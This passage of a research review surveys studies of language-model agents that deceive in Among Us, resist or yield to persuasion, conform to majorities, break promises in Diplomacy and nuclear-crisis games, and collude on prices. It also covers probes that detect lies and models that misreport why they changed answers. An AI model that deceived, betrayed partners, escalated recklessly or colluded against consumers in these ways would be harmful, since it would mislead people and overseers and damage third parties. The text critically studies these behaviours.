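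The measure of the probe's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the game, the probe reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

The figure for deception may overstate how well a probe detects it, because the probe could score well by picking up a player's role instead of any intention to mislead. Every prompt states the role, and GPT-4o-mini's labels for deception nearly coincided with being an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this risk. They also found internal features that tracked deception well in Llama 3.3, but could not use them to make the model lie less. Small adjustments to the features had no effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate.

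Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, ran a cleaner test. They look only for statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. In one experiment, two specially trained models both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying, because its training had given it that goal, while the other was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure and any reasoning was removed, so the probe could not have relied on the wording, yet it separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. However, the probe is not designed to catch statements that are true but misleading, such as Red's remark about Yellow.

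### Ability, willingness and disposition

An impostor in Among Us deceives because the role requires it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that the deception is still open-ended, since they give the models only the rules and no examples or personalities. The model has to work out for itself that it needs an alibi and what that alibi should be, which is good evidence that it can deceive. But an impostor has to hide to win, and the list of actions even includes faking a task. The models have probably also read about Among Us in training. A model that follows instructions will therefore try to deceive, whatever it would do without the assigned role.

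A model's ability, willingness and disposition to deceive are easy to confuse. Ability is how often it succeeds when it tries. Willingness is how often it tries when told to. Disposition is how often it tries when nobody has asked it to and it could pursue its goal honestly.

Recent results show that a model can be good at persuasion but often refuse to manipulate. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. The tests do not include hidden-role games, but some require deception. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five reliable tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Its low scores were largely due to refusals, such as declining every round of a game in which it had to trick another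 model into saying a codeword.

In another test, a model writes paragraphs to convince a listener of a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If a correction never convinces the listener of the falsehood, the overall score is roughly

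share of paragraphs that support the claim × success rate of those paragraphs

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives about 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. A model that always complied and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.63, despite being less persuasive. The 91% may somewhat overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasiveness if it chose to argue mainly for the more plausible falsehoods. Even so, a low score on such a test is poor evidence that a model cannot deceive.

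There is less evidence on how disposed models are to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues observe that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so they collected examples using deception games, instructions to lie, pressure, and conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso likewise call it "surprisingly hard" to elicit deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite recent incidents in which autonomous agents tried to mislead people. These incidents show that deception happens outside games, but not how often.

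A model's tendency to manipulate others may also depend heavily on the situation. Zaman and colleagues (2026) compared how often six models manipulated others in six environments, and Dementaviciute and colleagues report that the models' rankings barely correlated from one environment to the next (0.055 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. If that is right, a model's behaviour as an impostor is weak evidence of what it would do in a market or an office.

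### Agents persuading agents

Studies of persuasion usually ask the listener for its opinion before and after a conversation. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), one agent has to win another over to a claim. The listener rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), the two exchange messages, and the listener gives a final rating. The measure of persuasion is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

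if agreement rises: (final − initial) / (5 − initial)

if agreement falls: (final − initial) / (initial − 1)

A listener that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, while one that moves only one point, from 2 to 1, scores −1.

Bozdag and colleagues tested how well language models could persuade one another of 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most effective persuaders, and most of the persuasion happened in the first two attempts. The type of claim affected how easily a model was persuaded more than it affected how persuasive a model was. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false answers than Llama 3.3 70B, but more easily persuaded on debatable claims. The persuader never argued for the correct answer to a factual question, so the experiment could not measure how easily models are persuaded towards the truth.

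The effect of persuasion also depended on the topic in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024). Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decision in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion had little effect where the right choice was clear. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

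A change in rating is evidence of persuasion only if the listener would otherwise have given the same rating again. Bozdag and colleagues checked this by asking each listener for its opinion five more times without presenting any argument. For most models, the first rating was within about half a point of the average of the repeats, but for Llama 3.1 8B the gap averaged 1.13 points on the five-point scale, so some of its apparent changes of mind were probably random variation.

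They also tested whether listeners acted on their new opinions. After a conversation about a false answer, the listener took a multiple-choice test that included both that answer and the true one. Depending on the model, listeners both said they agreed and picked the false answer in 64% to 78% of cases, so their agreement was often more than politeness.

In some conversations about false claims, a strong listener convinced a weaker persuader of the truth. The listener then reported high agreement because it agreed with what the persuader was now saying. When the program reminded it of the original claim and asked for a final decision, its agreement dropped sharply. A researcher who looked only at ratings during the conversation would have counted this as successful misinformation.

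### Yielding to a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with it. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this experiment to language models. Each model first answered 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions alone. It then answered them again after six other agents had all given the same answer. The experimenters determined those answers in advance, in four versions:

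- Correct Guidance: the others give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the others give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the others answer earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer.
- Doubt: the others answer earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer.

The table shows how many of a model's wrong answers became right under Correct Guidance, and how many of its right answers became wrong under the other versions.

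| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The small Qwen2 model copied the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. The larger models accepted corrections more readily than errors, but the group did not necessarily help them, because a model that usually answers correctly has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Wrong majorities lowered accuracy about as much as correct ones raised it. Qwen2 72B gained 16.1 percentage points with correct peers and lost 17.5 with wrong ones, while GPT-4o gained 13.2 and lost 14.9.

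Weng and colleagues also count changes in the Doubt version as conformity, but in these cases the model abandoned its own right answer even though everyone else now gave that answer. This looks like distrust of a group with a bad record, or confusion caused by the earlier wrong answers. In every version, some answers would also have changed if the model had answered the question twice on its own, so the rates probably overstate the group's influence.

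The size of the majority also affected the rate. Llama 3 70B's rate in the Doubt version fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six others agreed. Asking the model to double-check its answer reduced its rate in the Trust version from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen2 often switched to the majority's answer when it reconsidered.

The models did not reliably explain why they had changed their answers. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which the models had followed the group or abandoned a right answer. Llama 3 70B reported the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

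### Agreement without persuasion

Agents can come to agree without influencing each other, especially when they run on the same model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. Two copies answer separately and disagree. They then hold a discussion that has no effect, and each answers again at random with the same probabilities. Their new answers will match 68% of the time.

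| Second answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 |

The discussion appears to settle 68% of disagreements, 16 out of 17 of them correctly. In a transcript, the agents would seem to find the right answer by arguing. Researchers can show that this impression is false by having the same agents answer twice with no conversation in between.

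Training adds to the problem. An assistant trained to please people may accept a partner's view for the same reason that Isabella in Smallville accepted a Shakespeare reading at her party. A partner that states its answer without reasons is a better control for this than repeating the question, which misses the effect because the agent gives way only when someone disagrees with it. In Weng and colleagues' single-round tests, partners gave only their answers, and agents still changed many of their own. Researchers need to show that an argument has more effect than the bare answer before crediting it with changing an agent's mind. The same confusion affects simulations of fake news, rumours and herd behaviour, and a later section describes attempts to reproduce those simulations.

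## Do agents keep promises and carry out threats?

Promises and threats are about what the speaker will do later, unlike an impostor's lies in Among Us, which are mostly about what has already happened. A speaker can therefore mean a promise or threat and still have a reason to break it when the time comes. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose segregation model appeared in the first section, wrote about this problem in the 1960s. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he held that a credible threat depends on showing resolve and limiting one's own future options, and that strength alone is not enough. If carrying out a threat would hurt the speaker, an opponent has no reason to believe it unless backing down would hurt the speaker even more.

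### A threat that is not credible

Suppose a town has only one shop, and a newcomer is thinking of opening a rival. The existing owner threatens to start a price war if the newcomer does.

| Outcome | Owner's payoff | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Newcomer enters, owner shares the market | 4 | 3 |
| Newcomer enters, owner starts a price war | 1 | −2 |

A newcomer who believed the threat would stay out, since 0 is better than −2. But once the newcomer has entered, the owner gets 1 from a price war and 4 from sharing. A newcomer who works this out ignores the threat and enters.

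Now suppose the owner first signs a contract to pay a third party 5 if it shares the market. Sharing would then leave the owner with −1, so it would fight. The owner gains by making sharing worse for itself, because the newcomer stays out and the owner keeps its 10 without paying the penalty. Any penalty above 3 has this effect.

Reputation can have the same effect without a contract. Let *w* be the chance that another newcomer comes along after each one. Suppose a single price war would scare off all later newcomers, while sharing would encourage them all to enter. Fighting costs the owner 3 now and earns it 6 more for each later newcomer, so it pays if

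6*w*/(1 − *w*) > 3, which means *w* > 1/3

If everyone knows which newcomer is the last, the owner has no reason to fight that one. Fighting the one before it would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first newcomer, so the threat is never credible. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

Promises have the same problem, and experiments with language-model agents use four main ways of supporting them.

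| Device | What happens if the speaker breaks its word |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing, because the message is free and binds nobody |
| Reputation | Others may find out and treat the speaker worse later |
| Enforceable contract | The simulation's code makes the speaker pay |
| Published decision program | The speaker cannot break it during play, because a program that others can read makes the choice |

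Cheap talk can still be useful when players want the same thing, such as choosing the same letter in the naming game. It is least reliable when the speaker gains by doing something other than what it announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in six games, each played only once. Agents publicly announced an action and then chose one in private, and the choice differed from the announcement in about 56.6% of scenarios.

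Not all of these broken promises were selfish, since Shi and colleagues also counted ones that helped everyone, helped only others or harmed both sides. Most of the models usually broke promises without saying so, though that does not show that they had failed to notice. In a game played once, breaking a promise brings no later penalty, so a model that maximises its points should do it whenever that earns it more.

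### Diplomacy and Cicero

The board game Diplomacy is the main test of promises that nobody enforces but that players can remember. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War, and a player wins by capturing enough of the provinces called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate, then submit secret orders that take effect at the same time. Units of equal strength block each other, so players need their neighbours' support to make progress. England may promise to help a German fleet into Sweden, but Germany has to submit its own orders before it finds out whether England kept the promise. Allies are also competing to win, so in most alliances somebody eventually has a reason to betray an ally.

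In 2022, Meta published Cicero, a system that combined a planning program with a language model. The planner selected moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them:

message ~ *p*( · | the conversation so far, the planned moves)

Cicero's messages were supposed to reflect its plans at the time it wrote them. If it told another player that it would move a French fleet to Portugal, it was supposed to be planning that move, but it could still break the promise if its plan changed later. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

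Those results did not show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It also did better than people playing the same powers. As Austria, for instance, it finished with 7.9 supply centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people.

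Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another to measure the value of communication. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centres over random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero therefore seems to be strong mainly because of its tactics, although messages may matter more in games with people.

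Cicero was less persuasive than people. Human players adopted 10.9% of the moves it suggested to them, compared with 21.1% of those suggested by other people. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. But automated analysis found broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. The differences between these last three rates are uncertain because only about half of the cases the software flagged were really broken commitments.

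General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without a specialised planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked promises in eight games per model, using GPT-4o to judge whether the players kept them. Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The models most often broke promises of support or joint attack.

The fiftyfold difference between these models' rates and Cicero's may overstate how much more often they betrayed others. Cicero's rates are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, while *Democratizing Diplomacy* gives shares of promises. It also counts indirect violations and failures to act, so some broken promises may be due to forgetfulness or poor planning. Researchers would need to apply the same method to people to tell whether a rate of 35% is high.

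### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

Payne studied threats as well as promises in games where two players, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then privately forecast the opponent's move. It then wrote a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the steps, but the program gave each one a value between −95 and 1,000. Payne counted an action as matching the signal if their values were within 50 points.

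| Model | Matched the signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne describes Claude as building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high. Its signals and actions matched 84% of the time below 200 points on the ladder. Between 200 and 500 points, they matched 27% of the time, and 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled.

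The uneven spacing of points on the ladder may explain part of this pattern. An agent that announces a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sends troops across the border (50 points) counts as keeping its word, but one that announces a limited nuclear strike (450 points) and goes one step further (575 points) does not. Measuring the gap between announcement and action in steps instead of points would be a fairer test of whether Claude became less reliable as the stakes rose.

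One of the most dramatic examples of deception is doubtful. In the 19th turn of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes worth 725 points and chose exactly that action. A random accident built into the simulation then raised the action to 1,000, which is all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through. GPT-5.2's threat and action did differ a turn earlier, when it threatened a nuclear attack but carried out only conventional operations.

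It is also unclear whether a signal could deceive anyone about the current turn. The paper's appendix describes signals in one place as communication within a turn and in another as visible to opponents only on the next turn. If the second description is right, a signal could affect opponents only through the speaker's record.

Opponents backed down on the next turn after only 27% of the 285 conditional threats. To tell whether threats had any effect, researchers would need to compare this figure with how often opponents backed down in similar turns without a threat. The figure also does not measure how often agents carried out their threats, which can be determined only from cases where the opponent did what the threat was meant to prevent.

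### What changed with a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, up to a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Near the end of one game that it was losing, it reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover.

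This fits the idea that an agent becomes more willing to take risks when it can no longer wait. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, the prompt told both leaders that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the prompt told them to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

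The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, but a player who made one would usually have lost territory.

The prompts also supplied some of the leaders' character. They described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote in that role that unpredictability was a tool. The study covered 21 plays of one crisis game between invented states, so it cannot show how these models would advise a real government, where people would check their advice and a mistake could kill millions.

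### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change the game so that keeping an agreement is in their interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six models in four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points. The payoffs become:

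| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the choice to it. It could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting independently. If the partner defects without delegating, the player gets 1 by either delegating or defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing alone.

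In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the group voted to select one. Each agent could still reject the chosen contract or decline to delegate to the chosen mediator. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which successful models became more common over time.

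| Device | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts raised the average payoff by 0.73, mediators by 0.62 and repetition by 0.52. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate, and the gap disappeared when those models became rare. Models also benefited unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56, partly because Claude could be too generous to models that defected.

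These results show that agents can design and accept useful commitments, but not that agents keep them, because the code made the payments automatically once everyone had signed a contract. Reputation is a better test of whether agents cooperate without enforcement, and it was the least effective device. More information about the past even seemed to reduce cooperation.

Cooperation among the players is not always good for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same devices could help agents collude. The next section covers collusion on prices.

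### Reading each other's programs

In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program that chooses its moves and receives the opponent's code as an input. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies of this program earn 3 points each per round. If one player switches to a program that always defects, both players get 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The published code makes a promise to cooperate credible even in a single round.

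An agent must understand its opponent's code to take advantage of this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

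They then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs for ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each match after the first, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents only had to maximise their score, others had to do so without deceiving anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive.

Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but honest agents, which were told to avoid deception, lost only a moderate amount to them. A simulation modelled how these two types and a third, which only maximised its score, would spread. Populations playing the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type, while the score-maximising type took over in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

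The programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves rather than its code. Their cooperation may therefore have depended more on repetition than on published code. The main experiments had no version in which programs could not read each other, so they did not measure the effect of code-reading on cooperation. The commitment was also temporary, since an agent could replace its program after ten rounds.

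### Why an agent might keep its word

An agent that does what it announced may not be treating the announcement as a commitment. The promise may still be in the prompt, so a matching action is the natural continuation. In Payne's simulation, for example, the agent wrote its signal and chose its action in the same decision step. Characters in similar stories in the training data may also usually keep their promises. Or the agent may have worked out that breaking its word would leave it worse off later. It might also have made the same choice without the promise, so an experiment needs a control group of agents that make no promise.

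The prisoner's dilemma from the first section could distinguish between these explanations. An agent promises to cooperate with a partner that is scripted to cooperate. Breaking the promise earns 5 points instead of 3, but the program later deducts a penalty that the agent knows in advance. An agent that weighs the penalty against the gain should keep its promise when the penalty is above 2 points and break it when it is lower.

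Researchers could delete the promise from the prompt while keeping the stated penalty for defecting. This should have little effect on an agent that responds to the penalty, but should change the behaviour of one that was continuing its own earlier text. They could also keep the payoffs the same but change the story from one about loyal friends to one about rival spies. If the agent then breaks its word more often, it is probably following what usually happens in such stories.

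The existing studies cover only parts of this design. The agents in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* broke more than half of their promises when breaking them had no later consequences, so having made a promise is often not enough to make an agent keep it. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that cooperation in repeated play hardly changed. This does not rule out calculation, because with their payoffs cooperation can be a best response whenever the chance is at least 0.5, so a calculating agent could behave the same way throughout the range they tested. Their results for reputation are harder to reconcile with calculation, because agents cooperated more when future rounds were less likely.

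A test of threats could use the shop owner's game with a scripted newcomer that always enters, so the owner must always decide whether to carry out its threat. The prompt would explain that a price war keeps all later newcomers away. An owner that maximises its expected profit should share the market when the chance of another newcomer is below 1/3 and fight when it is above 1/3. An owner that fights whatever the chance is not responding to the profit it would lose later by backing down.

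## How do agents behave when they compete in markets?

Sellers who want to keep prices high must both promise not to undercut each other and threaten a price war against anyone who does. In the simulations below, sellers cannot sign binding contracts like those in the previous section, so only their own choices can keep prices high.

### Two shops with the same product

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 20 per unit. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and buy 100 − *p* units in total at price *p*. The shops' joint profit is

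(*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*)

This is highest at a price of 60, when customers buy 40 units and each shop earns 800.

| Prices | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 60 | 800 | 800 |
| A charges 59, B charges 60 | 1,599 | 0 |
| Both charge 20 | 0 | 0 |

Shop A wins every customer and nearly doubles its profit by charging 59. Shop B then has a reason to charge 58, and the undercutting can continue until both charge 20, when neither can gain by changing its price. Economists call this the competitive price, and any price above it supracompetitive.

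If the shops compete repeatedly, B can punish a price cut. Suppose B charges 60 until A undercuts it, then charges 20 in every later round. Let *w* be the chance that each round is followed by another. A expects to earn 800/(1 − *w*) if it stays at 60 and 1,599 if it undercuts, so it does better by staying when *w* is at least about 1/2. If another round is certain, a single round at 20 is just enough to deter A, because undercutting gains it 799 now and loses it 800 in the next round.

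Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without discussing it. Researchers who study pricing software often use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. The term in this sense does not imply that the sellers made an agreement, or even that they punish those who cut prices.

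### Pricing agents that cannot talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 periods. (They last revised the paper in August 2026.) Earlier researchers had found supracompetitive prices with Q-learning, an older method that learns by long trial and error. The language-model agents needed no such training. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It did not know the demand formula:

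units sold by seller *i* = 100 × e^((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

In this market, the products differ, so a seller that charges more than its rival keeps some customers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92. The incentive to undercut is weaker than in the example with the two shops. By this formula, if both sellers charge 1.92, one can raise its profit from about 34 to 41 by cutting its price to 1.65.

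Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit, but varied the next sentence of the instructions. In one version, they told agents not to undermine profitability. In the other, they mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

| Agents | Runs | Price | Profit per seller |
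|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | – | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting version | 21 | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting version, told to prefer earlier profits | 12 | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability version | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | – | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-4 set significantly higher prices with the profitability version than with the undercutting version, sometimes above 1.92. Agents with either version always said that undercutting usually increases sales, so the difference was not due to new information. When one agent of each kind competed, both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the one with the undercutting version charged less and earned more.

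Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found that the result is not limited to old models. Its profits were lower than its prices would suggest, and its median price was only 1.72, so prices in some runs were probably high enough to reduce the sellers' profits.

### Evidence about price wars

Fish and colleagues then looked for what caused the high prices. They split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Software that compares meanings classified 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profitability version, and these agents also charged more.

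To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both cases, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

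These experiments show that agents act on statements about price wars in their plans. But the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the two benchmarks, and few plans mention price wars, so there are probably other causes.

There is less evidence that agents punished price cuts. For agents with the profitability version, Fish and colleagues estimated the following relationship from the second and third hundred periods:

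price now = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price

For agents with the undercutting version, the last coefficient was only 0.022. Both are positive, which is what punishment would produce, but the reactions may be too mild to deter anyone. If a rival cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and kept it there, the equation predicts that the agent would eventually lower its own by about

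0.27 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.05

The rival would then earn about 39 per period, still more than the 34 it earned at 1.92. The equation describes average reactions to the price changes that occurred, so agents might respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

### Dividing products between firms

Firms can also avoid competing by each selling something different. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms two products and had them choose quantities for 50 rounds. A revised version of the study uses models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always paired with copies of themselves. The price of each product is

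price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

In the main version, each firm pays 40 per unit to make one product and 50 to make the other, and its rival's costs are reversed. In the single-round equilibrium, both firms make both products, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,440. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

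In one GPT-4.1 run, the firms divided the products completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its equilibrium level. Full collusion would have lowered it to 67%. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted production enough to harm consumers.

Firms never returned to a product they had stopped making, although under full collusion each could have earned about 200 more in the short run by doing so. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. But each prompt listed the last 15 rounds, so the agents may simply have continued the pattern. Specialising in the product that is cheaper to make is also an obvious plan, though agents in another run divided the products even when the costs were almost equal, at 49 and 50.

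Researchers now also use these markets to study how to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) extends the two-product market, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on the work of Fish and colleagues.

### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments paired identical models, but competing companies may use different software and have different aims and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied such differences using agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

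| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
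| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The theory behind the two shops predicts several of these results. A short-sighted seller cares less about a future price war, so it has more reason to undercut. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices can't reliably detect a price cut or punish it. More sellers also make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit but could still win the whole market by undercutting. With *n* shops, each would earn 1,600/*n* at a price of 60, and staying there pays only if

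*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* (approximately)

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 4/5 for five. The fall in prices from three sellers to five fits this prediction, but the rise from two to three does not.

The result for one patient and one short-sighted agent is weaker evidence that the agents influenced each other than it seems. If the 10% averages both sellers' prices, it is close to 11%, the midpoint between the 22% for two patient agents and the 0% for two short-sighted ones, so the result would look much the same if each agent had ignored the other.

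Keppo and colleagues found the same main patterns with GPT-5-mini. The effect of patience contrasts with the finding of Fish and colleagues that GPT-4 agents charged the same when told to prefer earlier profits. But Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents how much less later profits were worth, and even a calculating seller would keep its price high if it valued later profits enough.

### High prices without strategy

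An agent may set a high price because it has learned to respond to a rival, or because it habitually adds a large mark-up whatever the rival does. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the same agent alone, against a rival whose price never changes, and against one that punishes price cuts. The table shows these tests for the two shops, assuming that each seller knows how its rival will behave.

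| Situation | Habit of charging 60 | Undercuts the rival's current price | Weighs the rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rival always charges 30 | 60 | 29 | 29 |
| Rival always charges 60 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Rival charges 60 but starts a lasting price war after any cut | 60 | 59 | 60 |

With no rival, charging 60 is good pricing, but an agent that charges well over 60 has a habit of overpricing. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because only a seller that weighs its rival's response should undercut in one case and not the other. An agent that keeps charging 60 against the fixed rival gives up 799 every round for no benefit.

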